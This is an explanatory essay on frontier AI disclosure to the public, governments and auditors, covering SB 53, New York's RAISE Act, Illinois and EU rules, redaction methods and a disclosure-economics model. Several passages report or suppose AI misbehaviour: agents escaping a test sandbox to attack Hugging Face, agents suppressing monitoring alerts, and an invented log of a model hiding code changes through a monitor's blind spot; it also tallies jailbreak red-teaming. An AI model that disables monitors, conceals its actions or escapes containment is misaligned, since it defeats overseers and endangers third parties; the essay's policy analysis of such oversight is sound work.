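# Disclosing Frontier AI Information to the Public, to Government and to Independent Auditors

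## What AI developers know and whom they can tell

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. They test their models before anyone else can, use them internally, and are the first to see them fail, so they hold most of the evidence about how dangerous the models are. Outsiders who have to judge that danger need access to this evidence. A developer can publish it, report it to a public authority, or show it to an independent auditor under a non-disclosure agreement. For years developers decided for themselves how much to disclose. Laws in the European Union and California now require some disclosure, and laws in New York and Illinois will do the same from January 2027.

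The models in question are foundation models, general-purpose systems that take a great deal of data and computing to train and can then serve many different uses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "frontier" for the most capable of them. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators have used the amount of computing as a stand-in. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion), counting any later fine-tuning. A company that reached the same capability with less arithmetic would fall outside the law, so California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes.

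### What a developer knows

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, drew up a list of what outsiders would need to know about the models that developers use in-house. With the addition of what matters for released models, the inventory looks roughly like this:

- Test results, for released and unreleased models alike. Some are scores on public benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. Others come from the developer's own experiments on, say, whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon.
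- The safety framework, a document in which the developer states which severe risks it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. The major developers already publish theirs. How faithfully the staff follow it is a separate fact, and one that insiders are much better placed to know.
- Safeguards and their known weaknesses. These include systems that monitor what a model does, classifiers that screen requests and answers, and the record of each time a tester got past them.
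- Internal deployment, meaning the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before or without public release: which models, for which tasks, with how much supervision, and by whom.
- Computing use, or how the company divides its chips between serving customers, training new models and running models for its own research.
- Security measures against theft of the models and sabotage of their training.
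- Incidents, from a break-in to a model that deceived the people monitoring it.
- Model weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone who copies the weights has, in effect, copied the model, and can run it without the developer's monitoring. That sets them apart from everything else on the list.

### Why buying the product is not enough

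Anyone can pay for a released model and test it, and outside researchers learn much this way about what it can do and which tricks get around its refusals. But they test it with its safeguards on, so if it refuses to explain how to attack a power grid, they cannot tell whether it could have answered. Testing also does not reveal the company's security arrangements or recent near misses. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that there was "systemic opacity in key areas", including safety and security practices and developers' testing before release.

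The problem is worst with internal deployment. Charnock and colleagues are concerned with models that write the code that trains the next model, generate its training data, test it and maintain the systems it runs on. They call these privileged tasks. A model doing them has access that no customer would give it. If it were misaligned (pursuing goals its developer did not intend), or if an intruder had tampered with it, it could slip flaws into the code or corrupt the data its successor learns from. Customers might eventually notice something odd about the successor, but they would have no way to trace the cause.

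To judge that risk, an outsider would want to know how long the models run without a human steering them, whether seconds or days, and what share of their changes to the training code a human expert reviews. An outsider cannot work out either number from the product. Sometimes outsiders cannot use the model at all, because it is not on sale. Anthropic's staff used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of its development, and outsiders know this because Anthropic chose to tell them. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer does not have to publish the report that accompanies a release for a model it keeps to itself.

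Charnock and colleagues admit that a written report would not be enough, since a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if no outsider can check. They think the incentive to do so is weak, because regulators can later hold published commitments against the company. This offers little reassurance for internal deployment, because outsiders can identify a false statement only if they obtain contrary evidence, and the developer holds nearly all of it.

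Outsiders can learn more, though, when a developer gives them access that customers don't have. David Rein, who works at the evaluation organization METR, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents, and he found several previously unknown weaknesses. In 2026 METR also examined the strongest in-house models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with the companies' permission, and published a report on the risks of internal deployment across all four.

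### Three audiences, four questions

Public disclosure is information that a developer publishes for anyone to read. Government disclosure is information that the developer gives to a public authority, either because it must or because it chooses to, and the authority usually keeps it confidential. Auditor disclosure is information that the developer shows to an independent auditor under non-disclosure terms.

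An auditor, in this sense, is an outside person or body that uses non-public information to examine a developer's models or practices. Many auditors call themselves evaluators. A researcher who tests only the released product is not an auditor, because she has the same access as any other customer. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test models much as an auditor would, and Anthropic and OpenAI have given them non-public versions of their classifiers to attack. This was disclosure to government rather than to auditors, because both bodies belong to governments.

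Employees can also disclose information, and the state laws protect some of those who do. The developer does not choose this channel, which serves mainly as a check on whether the developer is honest in its own disclosures.

A developer can share the same information with the public, government and auditors in different amounts of detail. Charnock and colleagues favor a general public report, with sensitive details going to regulators or to evaluators such as METR. They leave the question of which facts each audience should receive to future work. Answering it requires comparing the routes, mainly by who sees the information, who can check it, who can act on it, and who might misuse or leak it.

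Suppose a model working on a developer's training code switches off part of the system that monitors it, then hides what it did. If the developer publishes an account of the incident, anyone can read it, including rivals and thieves. If the developer files a confidential report with the government, only a few officials can read it. If the developer tells its auditor, only the audit team learns of the incident.

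The developer's account may state that the episode happened once and lasted ten minutes. Checking this requires the logs, probably some access to the model, and enough skill to notice what is missing from the logs. Very few members of the public have the logs or access to the model. An official may have a legal right to ask for both but no colleague who can interpret them.

Acting on information takes some power. A customer can cancel a contract, a legislator can call a hearing, and an attorney general can sue. An auditor who discovers that the episode lasted three days can record this but depends on someone else to act on it.

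Disclosing information to more people increases both the number who could act on it and the number who could abuse it, so wider disclosure is not obviously better. An intruder might learn from a published account which part of the monitoring is weak. Hackers could break into an agency's files, and a member of the audit team could later take a job with a rival.

### Reasons for keeping quiet

Information that is worth money because competitors lack it is legally a trade secret if its owner also takes steps to keep it secret. For example, a developer that revealed how it divides its chips could give away its research strategy or alert rivals to a new training run well before release. Charnock and colleagues add that rivals who saw a company shift its chips toward internal research might feel compelled to speed up their own, which would harm others besides the company's shareholders.

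Other information is usually called security-sensitive because it would help someone cause serious harm, steal a model or damage national security. One example is the exact design of a monitoring system, which a thief, or conceivably a misaligned model, could use to avoid detection.

And some information is embarrassing. It shows that a safeguard failed, or that nobody had tested it properly.

The same fact can be a trade secret, a security risk and an embarrassment. Suppose human experts review only a tenth of the changes that AI models make to a developer's training code. From that figure, competitors could learn how far the company has automated its research, and an intruder could learn that tampering has a good chance of going unreviewed. Regulators and customers would learn that experts don't review most of the changes. The company could truthfully cite trade secrets or security as its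 reason for withholding the figure while caring mostly about its reputation, and outsiders who had never seen the figure couldn't tell which motive it had.

The distinction matters because only some of these motives are legal grounds for withholding information. SB 53 lets a developer redact its public documents to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but not to avoid embarrassment. A company that wants to withhold an embarrassing fact therefore has an incentive to cite one of the permitted grounds, and often one will fit.

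The level of detail matters too. Charnock and colleagues include the share of changes that are reviewed among the four disclosures they would ask for first, because they think these bring large benefits at little risk or burden to the company. That seems right for the percentage alone, but a map of which parts of the code go unreviewed would help a saboteur.

Policy should take developers' fear of embarrassment into account. Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer under pressure to publish its failings may examine its own practices less closely to avoid finding anything unpleasant to report. The developer then cannot tell the public, the government or auditors about the weaknesses it has missed.

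### Whom the laws cover, and from when

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). It covers every developer above the 10²⁶ threshold but places most of its duties on "large frontier developers", those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

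New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and, on March 27, 2026, signed amendments that align it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York and exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities.

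The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same thresholds. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and it too takes effect on January 1, 2027. The duties to publish a safety framework and to hire an independent auditor every year start on January 1, 2028.

The European Union's AI Act covers all providers that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market, and it adds duties for models with "systemic risk". PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025) puts the threshold for such models at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. These duties began on August 2, 2025, though providers have until August 2, 2027 to bring older models into compliance. The European Commission has had the power to enforce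 them since August 2, 2026. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's requirements. Most providers of the most advanced models have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

No US federal statute overrides the state laws, but the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that, as of late November 2026, Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, wanted to amend it to preserve state laws that are more protective than the bill.

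## Public disclosure: what is published and how outsiders use it

Public disclosure begins when a frontier developer publishes a document about its models on its website, where anyone can read it. Safety researchers look for weak tests, journalists for contradictions, and rivals for hints about the next model. Customers and investors can consult it before spending money, and a state attorney general can do so before deciding whether to sue. Most of these readers can do little more than complain or take their money elsewhere, but complaints sometimes lead to bad press, lost business or a court case.

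### What developers have to publish

*California SB 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the developer decides that a model could contribute to a catastrophe, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside evaluators, its protection of unreleased weights, and its handling of risks from in-house use. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human supervision, or a model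 evading its developer's or user's control.

The legislature left each developer to choose the thresholds and safeguards in its framework. A developer may weaken them later if it publishes the revised framework, with a justification, within 30 days. It must follow the framework it publishes.

Developers must also publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must state basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and other steps they took to follow the framework. A system card that contains all this meets the requirement. Because the law requires only summaries, readers get the developer's account of its tests but have no right to see the underlying logs.

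SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with the framework. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

New York's requirements are almost the same as California's because the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, uses most of the same wording. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while a California framework must describe how the developer "approaches" it. Large developers must also file a statement about their ownership and contacts with a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which will publish a list of the companies that have filed. The office can consider adding publication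 requirements by regulation. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, down from $10 million and $30 million before the amendment, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The act does not give private citizens a right to sue.

Under the EU's Code of Practice, most of the same material goes to officials. Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office their full framework and a report on each model with systemic risk. They publish only summaries of these, and only when publication is necessary to assess or reduce those risks. Separately, the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, which SB 53 does not require.

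Some developers wanted a law of this kind. In July 2025, nearly three months before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed rules that any level of government could adopt. The largest developers would publish a framework, certify that they were following it, and publish a system card with each model. The company suggested cut-offs of around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. It also wanted the law to forbid developers to lie about their compliance, partly so that existing whistleblower protections would cover employees who exposed the lie. It argued that companies could abandon voluntary disclosure as models grew more powerful, and that a legal duty would prevent this. SB 53 goes further than Anthropic's proposal on one point, because a developer that breaks its framework violates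 the law even if it never lies about it.

### From an announcement to a lawsuit

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment that was meant to have no internet access. The models got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. About 700 AI agents (models that use software tools with little human direction) took part over roughly two and a half days, according to California's complaint as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI announced the incident on July 21 and published a report about it on August 26.

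Without waiting for the report, state attorneys general told OpenAI in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), dated August 4, that it might have broken state and federal law, "based on facts already in the public record". Besides facts from OpenAI's own announcements, they quoted an account from four people familiar with the company's training practices, who described employees struggling to keep up with the data from simultaneous tests.

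California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of OpenAI in September and then served a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued the company on November 16. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office's claim that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public". As part of the case, Bonta alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of agents escaping while it assured the public that its tests ran under strict controls and constant oversight, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

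California Attorney General Rob Bonta used OpenAI's own publications as evidence in the state's lawsuit against the company, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He cited its October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, and a later research report on how more capable models become harder to supervise. OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that the state was singling it out for something every major AI lab had found.

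The complaint alleges, according to Xinhua, that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and had disclosed only 27 of them to the public. No court has tested those numbers, and some of the gap could come from different ways of counting. If the numbers are right, someone who carefully read everything OpenAI published would have known about at most a third of the incidents and had no way to tell that the others had happened.

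The state is suing two OpenAI entities, reportedly under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and under public nuisance law. Both are older and broader than SB 53. The state wants the profits from the practices, $2,500 per violation from each entity, and a court order to stop them. General consumer law of this kind also applies to statements that the AI statutes do not require companies to make, so developers have a reason to be accurate in blog posts as well as in system cards.

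Published failures also reach lawmakers, and OpenAI has tried to influence how they respond. In August the company asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models under training or evaluation for signs that the models could break into other organisations' systems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

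Outsiders had already tried to use OpenAI's published framework against it. On February 5, 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first release that the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the framework and therefore the law. Nolan (2026) reported the dispute for Fortune in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

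The argument was about what a "High" label triggers. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring special safeguards against misalignment at that level, meaning measures to stop the model itself from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI didn't appear to have these safeguards.

OpenAI had anticipated the problem in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). It wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that any internal deployment at the High level required the safeguards. It explained that it had meant to require them only when high cyber capability is combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It saw no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability.

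OpenAI concedes that a reasonable reader could have taken its framework to promise something the company did not deliver. It also admits in the system card that it has no robust tests of long-range autonomy and relied on proxies, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already had the world's top scores on benchmarks of autonomous work. The system card also reports that testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found the model still making progress on hard hacking tasks after tens of hours. That result is in tension with OpenAI's view, but it doesn't settle whether the model could have kept going without expert help, and readers can't find out from the card.

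Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the relevant passages did not look ambiguous to him. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of companies, only that they follow a safety plan they choose themselves and are honest about it.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. Bonta sued OpenAI nine months later, but the case centred on Hugging Face, and the Associated Press's report on the suit did not mention the February release. The complaint therefore produced press coverage but no public ruling on what the framework had required.

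A ruling would have been valuable. SB 53's good-faith exemption covers statements but not failures to follow a framework, so a court would have to decide what the framework meant. If it accepted a company's later explanation of its own vague wording, other developers would have an incentive to write vaguely. Still, the Midas Project made a specific legal accusation by comparing the framework with the system card, without a leak or special access. Before SB 53, it could only have complained that OpenAI had broken a voluntary promise.

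### When silence is bad news

Developers published frameworks and system cards before any law required them to. A theory that the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out in 1981 offers a reason why companies with something good to show would do this, and why the others might have to follow. If a seller can prove its product's quality at no cost, and buyers know this, they will assume the worst about a seller that stays silent, so eventually every seller discloses.

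In a simple example, four developers have true safety quality of 20, 40, 60 and 80. Each knows its own number. The public knows the four numbers but not which developer has which, and it values any silent developer at the average of the silent group. If all four stay silent, each is valued at 50, so the developers at 60 and 80 do better by publishing proof. The remaining two are then valued at 30, so the developer at 40 publishes too. The public can now infer that the last silent developer is at 20, so all four numbers become known without a regulator.

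Publishing is not free, however. Staff have to write the documents, lawyers have to check them, and rivals may learn from them. Suppose publishing costs each developer the equivalent of 15 points. The process now stops early:

| Developers still silent | Value the public puts on each | What the best of them would keep after publishing | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 40, 60, 80 | 50 | 80 − 15 = 65 | Publishes |
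| 20, 40, 60 | 40 | 60 − 15 = 45 | Publishes |
| 20, 40 | 30 | 40 − 15 = 25 | Stays silent |

The developers at 20 and 40 both stay silent, so the public values each at the average, 30. This puts the weaker developer ten points too high and the better one ten points too low. The better one still stays silent because proving its value would use up fifteen points to gain ten.

Public expectations also affect whether developers publish. If the public values a silent developer at 20, the developer at 40 would rather publish and keep 25 than stay silent and get 20. That outcome is stable too. A strong custom of publishing can therefore sustain itself even when publishing is costly, but it can also collapse if people stop treating silence as suspicious.

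All of this assumes that the public can check the claims. If it can't, the developer at 20 can claim 80 in its report, and so can every other developer. Readers then learn to ignore the number and go back to valuing every developer at 50.

A law that requires publication stops developers from staying silent but doesn't by itself make their reports true. SB 53 therefore penalises false statements, but whether this works depends on the chance of getting caught. In the example, a developer at 20 that the public believes to be at 80 gains 60 points. If one lie in ten is discovered, the penalty has to be worth more than 600 points to deter it. The actual maximum of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any company large enough to count as a large frontier developer. Several violations, a scandal or a consumer-protection suit would add to the penalty, but most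 of these also require somebody to discover the lie.

### How much developers publish

The best-known measurement is the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Its researchers score developers on 100 indicators, each a specific piece of information that a company may disclose about how it builds a model, what the model can do or how people use it. The first edition, in 2023, scored ten major developers. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, by Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, gives their average as 37 out of 100. The average rose to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14. The fall is partly due to changes in the index, because the researchers had revised some indicators and added companies, including xAI. Even so, the index doesn't support the idea that pressure alone pushes every developer toward openness. The low scorers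 stayed in business while largely withholding information, much as the theory predicts when publishing has drawbacks for the company.

The index measures whether a company discloses information, so a company can score well by fully describing a dangerous model. Many indicators, such as those on training data, have little to do with catastrophic risk. Few laws would require companies to disclose the missing information. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues compared the 100 indicators with six government policies, including the EU's AI Act, and found that 57 appeared in none of them.

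Voluntary disclosure also lets companies publish late or not at all. Leading companies had promised the Biden White House that they would publish reports on significant new models, but Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing safety test results, and OpenAI never issued a system card for GPT-4.1, according to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*. In the weeks after Gemini's release, outsiders could not tell whether Google had found something bad, found nothing, or not tested at all. For models above its threshold, SB 53 now requires the report to come out before or with the model, so such a delay would be illegal.

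Published reports can be frank. In the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, OpenAI disclosed that hired attackers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a safeguard across a range of forbidden requests, and found six complete ones. A separate group submitted 279 examples of dangerous material that one of the safeguards had supposedly let through, and 132 were confirmed. The UK's AI Security Institute built a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. A company that wanted only to look good would have left most of this out, and the institute's finding is harder to dismiss as company spin because it comes from a government body.

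Readers need to know what published test results mean. One independent analyst who reviewed OpenAI's biological-risk tests of o1-preview praised the company for publishing them but could not tell whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of high risk. He doubted that OpenAI could tell either. Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that the companies "both do the homework and grade the homework".

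### Risk reports or safety cases

The form of a published document affects what readers can do with it. A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough to use. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* argues that developers should publish risk reports instead. Such a report would collect the evidence, both reassuring and worrying, on how much catastrophic risk a company's models pose now and in the near future.

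The report would cover how well the company had kept its safety commitments and describe incidents, such as misaligned behaviour by a model, security breaches, and mistakes that could become dangerous if left uncorrected. It would include interviews with employees about the risks they see, and point out where the evidence was too thin to rule out a danger. It would not need to state an overall level of risk, as long as an expert reader could estimate that level from the report.

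Redwood argues that researchers whose job is to show that a model is safe will tend to look for reasons why it is. If the company is going to release the model anyway, managers will also want the argument to make the company look good. Redwood thinks staff who have to present the strongest evidence on both sides are less likely to fool themselves, but admits that they too could come under pressure to play down concerns. It also expects few companies to produce safety cases that hold up against the worst risks, and considers existing safety policies so vague that readers learn little from checks on compliance.

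The argument against requiring AI companies only to report what they know is that it doesn't make them prove their systems are safe. The companies hold most of the evidence and can avoid looking for more. If they had to make a convincing case for safety and failed, the natural conclusion would be that they should stop. But a report with little evidence may leave politicians thinking there is no compelling evidence of danger, which sounds like permission to continue.

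The GPT-5.3-Codex system card gives some support to this worry, because it shows OpenAI applying opposite burdens of proof to two risks. OpenAI could not rule out that the model had High capability in cybersecurity, so it took precautions. It also lacked good tests for long-range autonomy, but there it treated the absence of evidence as a reason why extra safeguards were unnecessary.

Redwood agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof. But it predicts that, in practice, companies will write bad safety cases, and that showing one is bad will not be enough to make anyone stop the companies. It would let a company include a safety case in a risk report, where others could criticise it. It also wants outside experts to review the report and the company's redactions.

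On balance, risk reports seem the better form to require companies to publish, because outsiders can do more with a list of incidents and failed safeguards than with a conclusion. A publication rule cannot settle whether a company should be allowed to proceed without a good argument for safety. SB 53 requires summaries of risk assessments and their results, which a developer could write in either form.

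### Problems with relying on publication

Companies can satisfy a publication rule and still tell readers very little. Social media platforms have published transparency reports since 2010, mostly on government demands for user data and on the content they remove. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues found that the platforms largely choose what to measure and how, so outsiders can't compare one company with another. The platforms also rarely give outsiders enough access to check the figures. Critics have called the reports marketing, and some have asked whether the money would be better spent fixing the problems. New voluntary reporting by major platforms has dropped steeply since 2021.

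Standard reporting rules can improve disclosure. After the EU's Digital Services Act specified what large platforms had to report, X disclosed that it had more than 2,000 content moderators whose primary language was English and no more than two each for Bulgarian, Croatian, Dutch, Hebrew, Italian, Latvian and Polish. X had little reason to volunteer these figures. An equivalent rule for AI might set a fixed definition of a loss-of-control incident and require companies to publish the count, which would have made the alleged gap between 80 and 27 much harder to create.

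Graham, in *Disclosure Dilemmas*, finds the same slow improvement in corporate accounts. The US securities laws of 1933 and 1934 did not at first give investors standardised reports, and they left out banks and railroads. Over the following decades, accountants, auditors and rating agencies came to depend on the information and pushed for more of it, and repeated crises led Congress to tighten the rules. She warns that such improvement can take years or decades, and that disclosure fails when people are too busy to use it or have no safer product to switch to. Her precedent is only moderately reassuring for AI, because AI capabilities are advancing much faster than accounting standards did. The improvement in corporate accounts also depended on professional auditors. Bommasani and colleagues, in their report for Governor Newsom, recommended pairing publication with independent checks, under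 the motto "trust but verify".

The example of the four developers also shows why a company can benefit from not looking for problems that it would have to publish, as Charnock and colleagues feared. Suppose each developer has an even chance of having run a safety test, publishing is free, and nobody outside knows who has tested. Some silent developers now have nothing to report while others are hiding poor results, and the public values a silent developer at about 43. A developer that tested and scored 40 therefore does better by staying silent, because the public can't distinguish it from one that never ran the test.

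An obvious response is to make the tests compulsory, which SB 53 does only in part. A developer that skips a test its framework promises is breaking the law, but it wrote the framework and could have promised fewer tests. Redwood warns of a related danger, that if an outsider works among the staff to write the risk report, employees may stop sharing bad news with one another for fear of seeing it in the report.

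California's complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company looked for problems and knew of more than 80 incidents but failed to publish them. The complaint also quotes the company's candid reports as evidence against it, and some lawyers at other developers will respond by advising their clients to write less down. A legislature could weaken that incentive by punishing concealment much more heavily than failures a company reports promptly. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act does this, since both set the same maximum penalty for failing to publish a compliant document as for failing to comply with the framework.

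Publication may also speed up the competition that makes AI dangerous. A developer that reads about a rival's new capability might cut its own testing short to catch up. This is plausible, but companies already advertise much of what would alarm a rival. OpenAI announced GPT-5.3-Codex with benchmark scores that put it ahead of its competitors, though no safety law required it to. A description of how a company tests for biological risk gives rivals much less reason to hurry, and they might copy the better tests. Charnock and colleagues' worry about computing power is more serious, because companies do not advertise how they divide it.

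Companies have an interest in stretching the trade-secret argument to cover more information. In December 2025 xAI sued to block a separate California law that requires developers of generative AI to disclose what is in their training data. It called the law an unconstitutional "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), and argued that the datasets are valuable because they are not public. SB 53 avoids some of this conflict by requiring summaries and letting developers redact trade secrets, so the company first decides what counts as a trade secret.

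## What is withheld from public documents, and how

Developers can publish a document with the sensitive parts removed, shortened, converted into other figures, reworded or held back until later. Readers lose something different each time, and with some methods they can't tell that they have lost anything. An invented passage from a developer's internal records shows the differences:

> In May the model ran 200,000 sessions on our training code, and the monitor flagged 400 of them. Staff read 100 of the 400, picked at random, and found 6 in which the model had tried to hide a change it made. In 2 of the 6 the change was in a file larger than 5 megabytes. The monitor cannot read files that large and had flagged those sessions for other reasons.

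Someone who reads all of this can estimate that the flagged sessions contain about 24 hidden changes, since 6 in 100 is 24 in 400. They can also see that the unflagged sessions may contain more, because the monitor has a blind spot.

### Five methods and what the reader loses

Redaction removes words and leaves a visible gap, so the reader knows that something is missing. The developer might black out the last two sentences because an intruder could use them to get past the monitor. The reader then doesn't learn about the blind spot, but she can still work out the estimate of 24. If the developer also blacks out the number 100, she loses the estimate too, because she can't tell whether staff found 6 cases in 100 sessions or 6 in 400.

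A high-level summary might read: "Monitoring identified a small number of sessions in which the model concealed changes." That is accurate, but it gives no numbers. It also omits that staff left 300 flagged sessions unread, and readers can't tell from the summary that this was left out.

A normalised figure turns a raw quantity into a rate, a share or an index. For example, the developer could publish six cases in 200,000 sessions as 3 per 100,000. This rate is calculated as if the 300 unread sessions were clean. Using the estimate of 24 cases, it would be 12 per 100,000, but a reader who has only the published rate can't recalculate it. Normalising can also be useful, and Charnock and colleagues recommend it for computing power. If a developer set its internal computing use in March at 100 and reported 180 for June, outsiders would see the rapid growth without learning how many chips it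 had, but they couldn't compare its use with another developer's.

Paraphrase keeps the finding but makes the detail vague. The last two sentences might become "In two cases the model used a type of file that the monitor handles less well." Readers learn that the monitor has a weakness, which they couldn't learn from the redacted version. But "less well" understates the problem, because the monitor can't read the file at all, and readers can't judge how common such files are.

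Finally, the developer can publish the whole passage in November, once the monitor can read large files. Readers then get it six months late, and a customer who signed a contract in July did so without seeing it. Charnock and colleagues suggest a short delay in publishing which internal and public models belong to the same family, but would give auditors and regulators that information immediately.

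### Redaction under SB 53

SB 53 has detailed rules for only one of these methods, redaction. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer may redact the documents it has to publish where this is necessary for one of five purposes:

- to protect the developer's trade secrets
- to protect the developer's cybersecurity
- to protect public safety
- to protect the national security of the United States
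- to comply with federal or state law

The developer must describe the character and justification of each redaction in the published version, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". It must keep the unredacted information for five years.

Nobody has to approve a redaction beforehand, and the clause does not require the developer to show anyone the removed text. The five-year rule makes most sense as a way to preserve evidence so that the Attorney General can ask for the text in an investigation, though he would first need a reason to investigate.

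The trade-secret ground for redaction covers the developer's own secrets. Martinez (2025) points out that developers often license information from other companies under non-disclosure agreements, and that the right to redact applies only to published documents. A developer whose system card touches on a supplier's secret would probably have to argue that some other law forbids publication, and a non-disclosure agreement may not be enough to show this. It is easier to leave the subject out of the card.

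SB 53 lets developers withhold information from a system card without redacting it. The card need only summarise the risk assessments, and leaving a fact out of a summary is not redaction in the ordinary sense of the word. The developer therefore has no duty to mark the omission, justify it or keep the original. A summary still can't be so selective that it breaks the ban on misleading statements, but the good-faith exemption gives the developer some leeway. A cautious lawyer would nearly always advise summarising rather than redacting.

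Redactions matter more in a safety framework, because the developer has to comply with the framework's commitments. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework after comparing the public passage on "High" cybersecurity capability with the system card. It could not have made this comparison if OpenAI had redacted the threshold or the safeguards that went with it.

New York's amended RAISE Act uses most of California's wording. In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI written before the March 2026 amendments, Hattingh (2026) noted that both states' laws exempt trade secrets from publication.

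Under the EU's Code of Practice, companies give the AI Office full documents. The public gets at most a summary, with no visible redactions, and may get nothing. Officials can compare the full version with whatever the company published. In California, by contrast, a company that redacts its public document can keep the full version in its own files.

### Trade secrets and the Constitution

California had a legal reason to let developers redact, because the US Constitution limits what a state can force a company to publish. xAI's lawsuit is testing those limits on AB 2013, a California law with no exception for trade secrets. AB 2013, enacted in September 2024, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind any system they offer to Californians. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the data, the number of data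 points (which can be a range), whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material, when the developer collected it, and whether the developer used synthetic data. The requirement took effect on January 1, 2026, and also covers systems released since the start of 2022.

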